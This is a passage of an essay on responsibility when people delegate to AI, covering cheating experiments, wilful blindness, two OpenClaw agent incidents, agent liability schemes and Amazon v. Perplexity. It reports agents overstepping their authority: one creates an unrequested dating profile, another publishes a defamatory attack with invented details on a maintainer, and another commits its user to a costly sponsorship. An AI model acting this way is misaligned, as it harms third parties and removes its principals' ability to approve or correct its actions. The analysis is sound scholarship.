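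One view is that the dial shows what Ruth is really like. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon describes a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen and seize the throne. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would behave unjustly, so people are just only when they have to be. The participants who reported for themselves faced no penalty for lying, but they had to watch themselves lie. The dial worked a little like the ring because it hid the details of the lie from the person who benefited. If Ruth stops being honest once she no longer has to look at what she is doing, perhaps she never cared about honesty and only disliked feeling like a liar.

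The opposite view is that disliking the feeling is a large part of being honest. Someone who leaves a stranger's wallet alone because she would feel like a thief is still honest. Ruth may want to be a person who has such feelings, though Köbis and colleagues call them a "moral cost" that delegation reduces, which makes them sound like something she would be glad to avoid. In the later studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves next time. This is only weak evidence that people want to keep such feelings, because the task was so quick that they may simply not have needed help.

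Ruth may also have one consistent attitude that produces both results, which is that she won't tell a lie but will take the money from one if she doesn't have to see it. A good enough simulation could predict that, but her proxy couldn't use the prediction to decide what to do, because the proxy has to send in either the true numbers or the false ones.

One way to decide is to show her the seven false reports before they go in and ask whether she wants to send them. In the experiment, participants with the dial saw the altered numbers only afterwards. The rules group came closest to this test, since its members had to choose each false number themselves, and about 75% of them were honest. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 60% of people would cheat with the dial but not by writing rules. We have more reason to treat the honest report as what these people prefer on reflection, because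 they would choose it when they could see exactly what they were choosing. The quarter who wrote dishonest rules also saw what they were choosing, so a proxy that lied for them would represent them faithfully.

### Choosing not to know

Earlier experiments had shown that people use ignorance as an excuse for selfishness even when no machine is involved. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the even split. In another version, participants could see their own payment but had to click a button to find out what the stranger would get. Clicking was free, yet nearly half didn't do it, and far fewer people acted fairly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) similarly found that when a machine checked people's die-roll reports, they cheated more on average if they didn't know how it made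 its decisions.

Courts rarely accept this sort of ignorance as an excuse. A courier who suspects his suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to open it can't escape conviction by saying he never knew. The test for such wilful blindness that the US Supreme Court set out in 2011 requires that a person believe something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Participants who used the dial fit the first part well. The honest total was fixed at 35 cents, so any extra money had to come from a false report, and most people could presumably work that out. The second part fits less well, because the participants didn't arrange to stay ignorant. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they had. People seem to have taken advantage of vagueness when it was available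 without seeking it out.

That makes little difference to their responsibility, just as someone who pays for a burglary is no less guilty for not knowing which window the burglar will use. Ruth didn't know which seven rolls the program would change, but she had good reason to expect it to change some.

A vague instruction is much more innocent when there is an honest way to carry it out. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, the researchers give the example of telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. But Ruth might say the same words and expect her program to find deductions she is entitled to. If it invents a donation to charity, she has to correct the return, but she may have done nothing worse than trust the program too much. She is more to blame if last year's refund was suspiciously large and she therefore sends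 off this year's return without reading it. If she leaves the program's log closed because she suspects what is in it, the rule about wilful blindness shows why she shouldn't benefit from the rule that a principal ratifies only what she knows about. Acts that she neither wanted nor had any reason to expect are a separate problem.

When the delegate is a person, some of the blame can fall on him. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let one participant either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to a delegate. If the delegate chose the unfair one, the people who lost out mostly punished him and largely spared the person who had passed him the decision. The delegate could have refused, as many human delegates did in the die-roll experiments. A program can't take a share of the blame, so more of it should stay with the person who gave the instruction.

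In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate most others would find various ways of dividing money. When the recipient had no say, participants rated a division as less appropriate if a language model made it on someone's behalf than if a person made it. Ruth might feel less guilty about letting a machine make a mean offer, but the person who receives the offer may well think worse of it.

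A person could avoid giving an instruction by picking an agent she expects to cheat, but she would still have decided to cheat. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people choosing someone to divide money for them tended to choose whoever would give away the least. Köbis and colleagues found that participants who could look at delegates' past reports also preferred dishonest delegates, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

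Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In the work on the collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group may lose its money unless its members pay enough into a common fund, people who had artificial agents play for them behaved more generously. The effect depends partly on how a system's builders let users instruct it. RealPage marketed its rent-setting software to landlords as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and in 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company over alleged price-fixing. A landlord who used the software may never have proposed a deal with a competitor, and RealPage had described the goal for him.

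Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they didn't know what would happen. Ruth's program could reply to her dial setting, "Anything above 35 cents means reporting numbers you didn't roll. Is that what you want?" She would then be in much the same position as the people who wrote rules, most of whom were honest. If she said yes, the program should still refuse, as many of the human delegates did even though it cost them money.

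## Two agents that acted without being asked: a dating profile and a published attack

In the die-roll experiments, people who turned the dial towards profit had at least hinted at what they wanted. In February 2026, the owners of two AI agents said their agents had done things they hadn't asked for at all. One agent made its owner a dating profile, and the other published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

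Both agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that an Austrian developer first released in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model, and sends it messages through an app such as WhatsApp. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that, unlike an ordinary chatbot, an OpenClaw agent has its own files and memory and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. A scheduler runs the model at regular intervals with a list of things to check. The model can then browse the web, send emails or publish text with whatever accounts and tools it has.

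Users shape an agent mostly by writing ordinary prose. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's character, and OpenClaw gives it to the model every time the model runs. The default version in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, as long as it tells the user. So both the user and the agent can change the agent's future character.

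An agent can also get instructions from a website. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Once a user has installed Moltbook's add-on, the agent fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows the steps in it, such as reading the feed and perhaps posting. The file includes encouragement to "be the friend who shows up." Some of what an agent does can therefore come from instructions that its owner has never read.

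### Jack Luo's dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what OpenClaw could do. According to The Star's *Hot bots*, a report by the news agency AFP, the agent then made him a profile on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening possible dates. It described him as the kind of man who would build you a custom AI tool because you had mentioned a problem, then take you on a midnight ride to see the city lights. The profile had not brought him any matches. Luo said that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

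One possible failure is that the agent had no authority. The instruction literally covers MoltMatch, a platform for agents, but an agent is authorized to do only what it can reasonably believe its principal wants. A human assistant with the same instruction would surely have asked before advertising his boss as single. Joining a dating site also differs from joining Moltbook, where an agent posts as itself. An owner who allows that hasn't allowed the agent to introduce him to strangers.

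Another possibility is poor fidelity. The only evidence is Jack Luo's own opinion, and many people would wince at a flattering description of themselves that somebody else had written. A better test would be to have him write a profile too, then ask his friends which one describes him, without telling them who wrote each.

OpenClaw agents tend to resemble their owners. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared the two sets of posts on 43 features, such as how often they mentioned cryptocurrency, how positive they were, and how long their words were. On many of these features, owners who scored high tended to have agents that scored high. The agents also resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users.

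Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, partly because even agents whose owners had written no public description for them resembled their owners. But those owners could still have described the agent's style in its character file, which the researchers couldn't see. Luo and colleagues also argue that the agents can't have influenced the owners, because the owners' posts came first. But they collected up to ten of each owner's latest posts without excluding those written after the agent started, so some owners may have begun posting about the same things as their new agents.

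The same study found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed sensitive information about their owners, including details of their work, health and finances. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do this. So a more accurate profile might have embarrassed Jack Luo more, if the agent had used his messages to tell strangers things he would share only with someone he knew better.

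Or perhaps the agent correctly guessed what he wanted but acted on it in the wrong way. He did want a partner, but someone who wants a partner may want to meet her through friends, write his own profile, or wait until his exams are over. The agent also may not have guessed anything, and may have joined MoltMatch only because it was another platform for agents. Even if it did guess, it could have been right without knowing anything about him, because many 21-year-old students would like to meet someone.

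All of these may be true, but the lack of authority seems the most serious. Even if the profile had been a perfect likeness, the agent would still have told strangers, without asking him, that he was looking for love. If he had asked for a profile and got this one, he would have had a clumsy draft to correct. The agent could have told him about the dating site for agents and asked whether he wanted a profile. He could then have said no, or said yes and fixed the text.

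June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, had a different complaint about MoltMatch. A profile for "June Wu", the third most wanted on the site, used her photographs, although she had no agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. Chong was not any agent's principal and had given no instructions to interpret, so the profile was an impersonation.

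### MJ Rathbun's attack

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Around 10 February an agent going by MJ Rathbun sent the project a small change meant to make the library run faster. Shambaugh rejected it. The project required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task for them than he would have spent making the change himself.

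Willison (2026) reports in a blog entry, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent replied with a link to an article it had written. "Judge the code, not the coder," it added. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The article, dated 11 February, was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in its title. Shambaugh writes in his own account, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised but continued sending code to other projects.

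The attack did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its article rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had made up. The code turned out not to matter, because the maintainers decided the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth the effort.

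About six days after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the operator's account and Shambaugh's analysis. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also told to manage its own reminders and to blog often, which saved the operator from getting messages about its work.

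The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

The operator also released the agent's character file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, champion free speech, and never let humans or other AI systems "bully or intimidate" it. The file includes rules against being "an asshole" and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is. People usually have to use elaborate prompts to trick a model into misbehaving, and the file contains none.

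The file lacks some restraints that appear in OpenClaw's templates. One version instructs the agent to ask before acting publicly when in doubt, and includes the line "You're not the user's voice". Another instructs it to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. Neither template is dated, so it's unclear whether somebody deleted such a line or the default in February never had one. An OpenClaw guide lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule for a character file, because such rules make an agent bland.

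### How much the agent did on its own

The agent's code, comments and articles were public, as were the times at which it posted them. From these times, Shambaugh worked out that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. A person working alone could hardly have kept that up, so a program was almost certainly running the account. But the attack came eight hours in, and the operator could have told the program to write it at any point before then.

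Almost all the evidence about what the agent was told to do comes from its operator, who has an interest in saying they gave no instructions. They haven't published a full log of their messages to it. The character file they released matches most of a copy the agent had posted, but the operator could also post on the agent's blog, so the two copies aren't independent. Their statement also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently because a "not" is missing.

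Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like the work of somebody out to cause trouble. But the operator stayed anonymous, waited six days and gave what Shambaugh considers a half-hearted apology, which counts against the agent having acted without direction. Willison also thought that an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that it would be easy to tell one to do it.

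Even if nobody ordered the attack, it's unclear who made the agent so combative. The operator claims not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down got into the file, and the agent could have added them itself. The line "Your a scientific programming God!", with its spelling mistake, looks more like a person's work. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote some of the file and the agent wrote the rest.

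### Was MJ Rathbun anyone's proxy?

Jack Luo's agent spoke to other people about him and on his behalf, whereas MJ Rathbun had its own name, website and accounts. Nobody could have mistaken the attack for the operator's opinion, because nobody knew who the operator was. In Sweeney's terms, MJ Rathbun may have stood in for a programmer, but it didn't stand for anyone.

If the operator secretly ordered the attack, MJ Rathbun was a mask in Hobbes's sense and the words were the operator's, just as a novelist who insults her rivals under a pen name has still insulted them. If the operator's account is true, the attack had no author in Hobbes's sense. Hobbes's rule that such an actor is bound by his own words does not help Shambaugh, because a program has no money to pay him and does not care about its reputation.

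How closely the agent resembled its operator therefore has little bearing on who should answer for the attack. Similarly, a dog's owner can't excuse a bite by saying the dog wasn't representing him. Whether the operator would never insult a volunteer or agrees with every word, they gave a program a public blog and told it not to ask before replying to people.

The agent posted an argument that its operator wasn't to blame. It wrote that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to the prompt, and that this operator had given guidance only after the attack. The agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment seemed confused. But an operator can switch an agent off, and this operator left it running for six days.

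### Who answers for it

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be hard to know whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user explicitly told it to. If the two owners are telling the truth, neither told an agent to misbehave; each gave an agent broad instructions, and it chose a bad way to carry them out.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases much like this. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they can know and control what it will do. Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it, so by our usual standards nobody can be held responsible.

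The attack on Shambaugh seems to fit. The operator said they had no idea what the agent would write. They switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw's developers had only given away a general tool. If the agent also rewrote its own character file, it had in a loose sense taught itself to be aggressive.

But we often hold people responsible for harm they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day is responsible for the fence it burns, even if they couldn't have known which fence it would be. Critics of Matthias can say that whoever sets a system running must likewise answer for the *kinds* of harm they should have foreseen. Yao (2026) reports in *Acting with AI* that the legal scholar Anat Lior takes a similar view of AI failures, which she considers foreseeable as a class even when a particular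 one isn't.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe it. Every harm is foreseeable if we describe it as "something goes wrong", but almost none are if we describe them as narrowly as "an article about Scott Shambaugh's insecurity". It seems sensible to choose the level at which somebody could have taken a precaution. The agent blogged about its work, had orders to push back, and published without review, so the operator could have foreseen that it might publish something false and unpleasant about a person. Reading its articles first would have prevented that. The operator had also kept the agent on an isolated system to protect their own personal data, so they had thought about the risk to themselves.

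Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind, which counts somewhat in the operator's favour. But this doesn't excuse the operator for keeping the agent running and leaving the article online in the days after the agent reported the bad reaction.

This makes the operator careless rather than malicious. If their account is true, nobody set out to smear Shambaugh, although he was smeared. Danaher has called a related problem the "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody quite deserves it. The apologies don't help much, because the agent's came from a program and the operator's was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

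There is hardly a gap in responsibility in the case of the dating profile. Jack Luo might have foreseen that his agent would join some site he didn't like. Nectar AI, which ran this version of MoltMatch, had much more reason to foresee that agents would sign up people who hadn't agreed, since signing people up was what agents did there. It could have asked each owner to approve the profile first. If another user had grown fond of the man described in the profile, Luo would owe her an explanation once he found out, but the company would deserve more of the blame.

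### Blaming the nearest human

People can also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control, and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is an airliner whose autopilot disconnected in flight, leaving the pilots to deal with a confusing emergency.

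Jack Luo is closer to those pilots than MJ Rathbun's operator is. Blaming Luo because he told his agent to join other platforms would attribute the whole failure to a few words from a student trying out a new tool. Rathbun's operator had far more control, having chosen the agent's models, given it a blog, and told it to stop asking. It would be fair to blame the operator, but not only the operator, because some company or group supplied the model that wrote the attack. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites, but the operator didn't say in their account which model wrote the attack.

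The nearest human can be blamed only if people can find him. For six days, nobody knew who ran MJ Rathbun. Moltbook required only an unverified X account, and running OpenClaw at home required no identification. Shambaugh contrasts this with Ars Technica, which admitted that it had published invented quotations, and whose reporter apologised and took responsibility. In both cases software produced falsehoods about the same man, but readers of Ars Technica knew whom to blame. Much of the apparent responsibility gap in the Rathbun case is the practical problem that somebody was responsible and Shambaugh couldn't find out who.

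### Tools, plans and drift

California law already prevents defendants from escaping liability just by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but it leaves open how to divide responsibility between users and developers. Yao proposes that courts examine the log of what the person and the agent did, find the step that caused the harm, and classify it.

| Kind of interaction | Who decides what | Who answers for harm |
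|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | The ordinary rules on defective products and warnings decide |
| Joint planning | The person sets the aim and the agent chooses the means, or the agent advises and the person acts | It depends on who controlled or approved the harmful step, and on what the person could check |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that the person never gave it | The developer, while the user is no longer liable |

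Yao's main example of joint planning is the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a way to get him to Davos, so the agent was still pursuing his goal, but he had never approved the deal. Yao would therefore consider holding the agent's builder or supplier responsible for making it able to commit him without asking.

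Yao doesn't discuss the dating profile, and it is hard to classify. If Jack Luo wanted to try out his agent on as many platforms as possible, the profile was a means to that aim, as the sponsorship was for Heyneman. If he only wanted to see what agents do among themselves, finding him a partner was a new aim and the agent had drifted. The log would contain the same message from him either way, so it can't settle which he wanted. On both readings, most of the responsibility would shift away from him, because he neither chose nor approved the profile.

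Yao treats the attack on Shambaugh as a mixture. Telling the agent to fix bugs and blog about them was joint planning, but the agent moved towards drift when it turned a rejection into a personal attack. Publishing the attack raises the same issue as the Davos sponsorship, since the operator had asked for a blog but never confirmed this article. Yao says the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. "Dont ask me" is strong evidence about the freedom they gave, and the six days are strong evidence about the warning signs.

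The proposal works less well when it moves liability from users to developers. Yao compares a user who sets only the aim to a customer who hires an independent contractor. The customer usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods, but the victim can sue the contractor. Nobody can sue MJ Rathbun, so Yao shifts liability to the developer or whoever deployed the agent. Here the operator was both the user and the deployer, so shifting liability between those roles would leave it with the same person. People may also supervise their agents less if drift releases them from liability. Yao partly guards against this by counting it against users when they knowingly relax their control.

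Yao would also require agents to describe any risky step, including publishing factual claims about someone, and get confirmation before taking it. That would have helped both Jack Luo and Shambaugh if the agents' owners had read the requests. Yao concedes that people may get used to clicking "yes", and MJ Rathbun's operator had already tired of being asked.

No court has yet tested the scheme as a whole, and it relies on logs that the person most likely to be liable may control. Yao argues that courts should therefore count a missing or selective log against whoever controlled it. That rule would count against MJ Rathbun's operator, who released the character file and a few short messages, but not the full log that might show whether they ordered the attack.

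## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose act is it in law?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, became the first American appeals court to rule on who is acting when an AI agent uses a website for somebody. Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop. Amazon's customers had given the assistant access to their accounts, but Amazon had not permitted that access.

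Suppose Ruth is logged in to Amazon in Comet on her laptop and tells the assistant to buy her a kettle. Comet loads a page from Amazon as any browser would. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant then sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, perhaps to click on a particular kettle. The assistant clicks on it in Ruth's browser, which sends the click to Amazon, and the process repeats with the next page. Amazon's computers exchange messages only with Ruth's laptop, although the instructions come from Perplexity.

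Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), says Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to a website, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a formal demand to stop, then sued in November 2025. Amazon compares such tools to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

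### Ruth's permission and Amazon's

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. It is a criminal law, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 can also sue. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, found that Amazon would probably win under this law and a similar Californian one, though she thought the question was close. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. She issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued.

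The Ninth Circuit had ruled similarly in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016. It held that Facebook could shut out another company even though Facebook's users had willingly given that company their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On this reasoning, Ruth can let somebody act for her, but she can't give permission on Amazon's behalf. Similarly, a tenant can send a friend to collect her post but has no right to let him into the landlord's office.

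A week later, the appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The judges who heard the appeal had trouble finding the right comparison. Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity, and Perplexity is then entering" Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

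### Why the court chose the user

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, first asked whether Perplexity itself communicated with Amazon's servers. The court found that it didn't, because every request went through the user's browser. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, notes that the court thought EFF's brief described the system most clearly.

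The court then asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the assistant. The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took this to mean a person, which in law includes a company. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," they wrote (p. 15, quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The assistant therefore couldn't be what accessed the computers. The court decided that the user had accessed them, and that Perplexity did not do so just by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

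The judges had to distinguish this from *Power Ventures*, where the company's systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. They found Comet more like the browser extension in a later case, which only collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. Comet does more than that extension did, but in both cases the company's servers never contacted the website.

They also relied on a rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, Ruth might have committed a crime by helping it. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the assistant might not choose the best price. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), Smith wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

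Calling the assistant a tool leaves open whose tool it is. Suppose a fraudster takes remote control of Ruth's laptop and orders himself a television from her account. Amazon's servers again receive messages only from her laptop, but nobody would say that Ruth was shopping. She had asked the assistant for a kettle, whereas the fraudster acted without any request from her. The court's result therefore can't rest only on the route of the messages and must depend a good deal on the user's instructions.

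In a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court says that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. But Ruth's direction may be only five words long, while Perplexity's servers determine every click. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do for their users. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, a provider will do so much that it becomes the one acting.

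### What the court left open

The judges wrote on page 17 that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled only on "access" under the two hacking laws and on how this assistant interacted with Amazon.com, based on the evidence they had. The case had not gone to trial, so they decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for other wrongs, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

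That footnote could matter to Ruth. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". It argues that if anyone is breaking those conditions, it is the customers. Perplexity persuaded the court that its users are the ones who visit Amazon, which may have made it easier to hold them to Amazon's rules. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users, perhaps even under the hacking laws.

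A company can also win under the hacking law and still lose for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against the company.

The court might well have ruled differently if the assistant had run entirely on Perplexity's servers. Ruth would type her request and close her laptop, and a browser in Perplexity's data centre would log in to her account. Perplexity's computers would then connect directly to Amazon's. That would remove the first reason for the ruling and make the case look much more like *Power Ventures*. Cooley and Wilson Sonsini warn developers that this design is riskier.

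Perplexity could still argue that the act was Ruth's, because she asked for the kettle and a program isn't a person, whether it runs in a data centre or on a laptop. Goldman mentions a copyright case in which the court held that customers of Cablevision's remote video recording service made the recordings, because they pressed the button. But that case wasn't about hacking, and Power Ventures had its users' permission too. A court that followed *Power Ventures* would probably find that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, and would then have to decide whether Ruth's permission was enough.

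Ruth might not be able to tell the two designs apart, since with either one she would make the same request, pay with the same card and receive the same kettle. The difference matters under the hacking laws because they concern who enters a computer, but it needn't affect who has bought the kettle.

### The case since August

Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court refused Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place.

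Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they did, the court's main factual reason for its ruling will no longer hold.

Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon could rely on those conditions without showing that Meta had broken into anything.

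At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices, the answer to who is accessing Amazon could also differ.

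### If Ruth had sent a person

If Ruth had sent a student to buy the kettle, the purchase's legal effect on her would depend on the common law of agency, the rules that judges have developed about acting for others.

As with any agency relationship, Ruth and the student would both have to consent, and Ruth would control the errand. The student could buy in her name whatever fell within his actual authority or any apparent authority that her own conduct had given him. He would also owe her loyalty, so he couldn't take a secret payment from a kettle manufacturer or sell her his own old kettle without telling her.

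The law also *imputes* an agent's knowledge to the principal, which means it generally treats her as knowing whatever he knows that matters to his task. If the shopkeeper tells the student that the kettle is second-hand, Ruth can't complain to the shop that nobody told her, even if the student forgot to mention it. The main exception is an agent who works against her for his own purposes.

Comet's assistant fits this description only in part. Ruth has some control over it, but it can't agree to serve her. A court also couldn't enforce a duty of loyalty against it, because it has no money to pay damages and no secret commission to hand over. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, argued in 2026 that software is an instrument and not a legal agent. The 2006 *Restatement* already treated a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under it, if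 the program malfunctions, even unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty instrument.

This can leave Ruth worse off than if she had sent the student. Suppose she sets a limit of $50 and gets a $400 kettle. If the student had bought it, the purchase ordinarily wouldn't bind her unless she had led the shop to think he could spend that much. But an instrument has no authority to exceed, and the order came from her account through a tool she had set to work. She could try to return the kettle or argue that the order was a mistake, but the law of mistake would help her mainly if the shop had reason to know something had gone wrong.

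Legal scholars, DeMott and Eliza Mik among them, disagree about how apparent authority bears on software. One argument for applying it is that the rule depends on what the principal does and what the outsider reasonably believes, so it shouldn't matter whether the intermediary has a mind. If Ruth tells a shop that her assistant places her orders, the shop can rely on this whether the assistant is a student or a program. The argument against is that authority is a power, and a tool can't hold one. On that view, each order is a message from Ruth, and ordinary contract law already lets the shop rely on what the message appears to mean.

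Both arguments usually lead to the same result. Under either, a shop that knows nothing about Ruth's $50 limit can hold her to the order. The results could differ if somebody else ran a program in Ruth's name and she carelessly let the shop go on believing it was hers. Apparent authority might then bind her to the program's orders, but a rule that people answer for the instruments they use would not, because she wasn't using the program.

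Deciding what Ruth knew is difficult for a different reason. Suppose the page said that the kettle was second-hand, and the assistant sent a screenshot of the page to Perplexity without telling Ruth. A court could treat the page like an unopened letter in Ruth's letterbox and ask whether she had a fair chance to read it, without deciding whether the assistant knew anything. That would be harsher on her than it sounds, since people use an assistant to shop largely to avoid reading the pages themselves.

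### Learning from agency law

Lawmakers can borrow ideas from agency law without deciding that programs are agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify likely problems. An agent may know things that its principal doesn't, have wide discretion, and fail to serve her interests. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, check his work or take him to court. Kolt thinks such incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be much less effective with AI systems that act very quickly, at enormous scale and for reasons that nobody can interpret.

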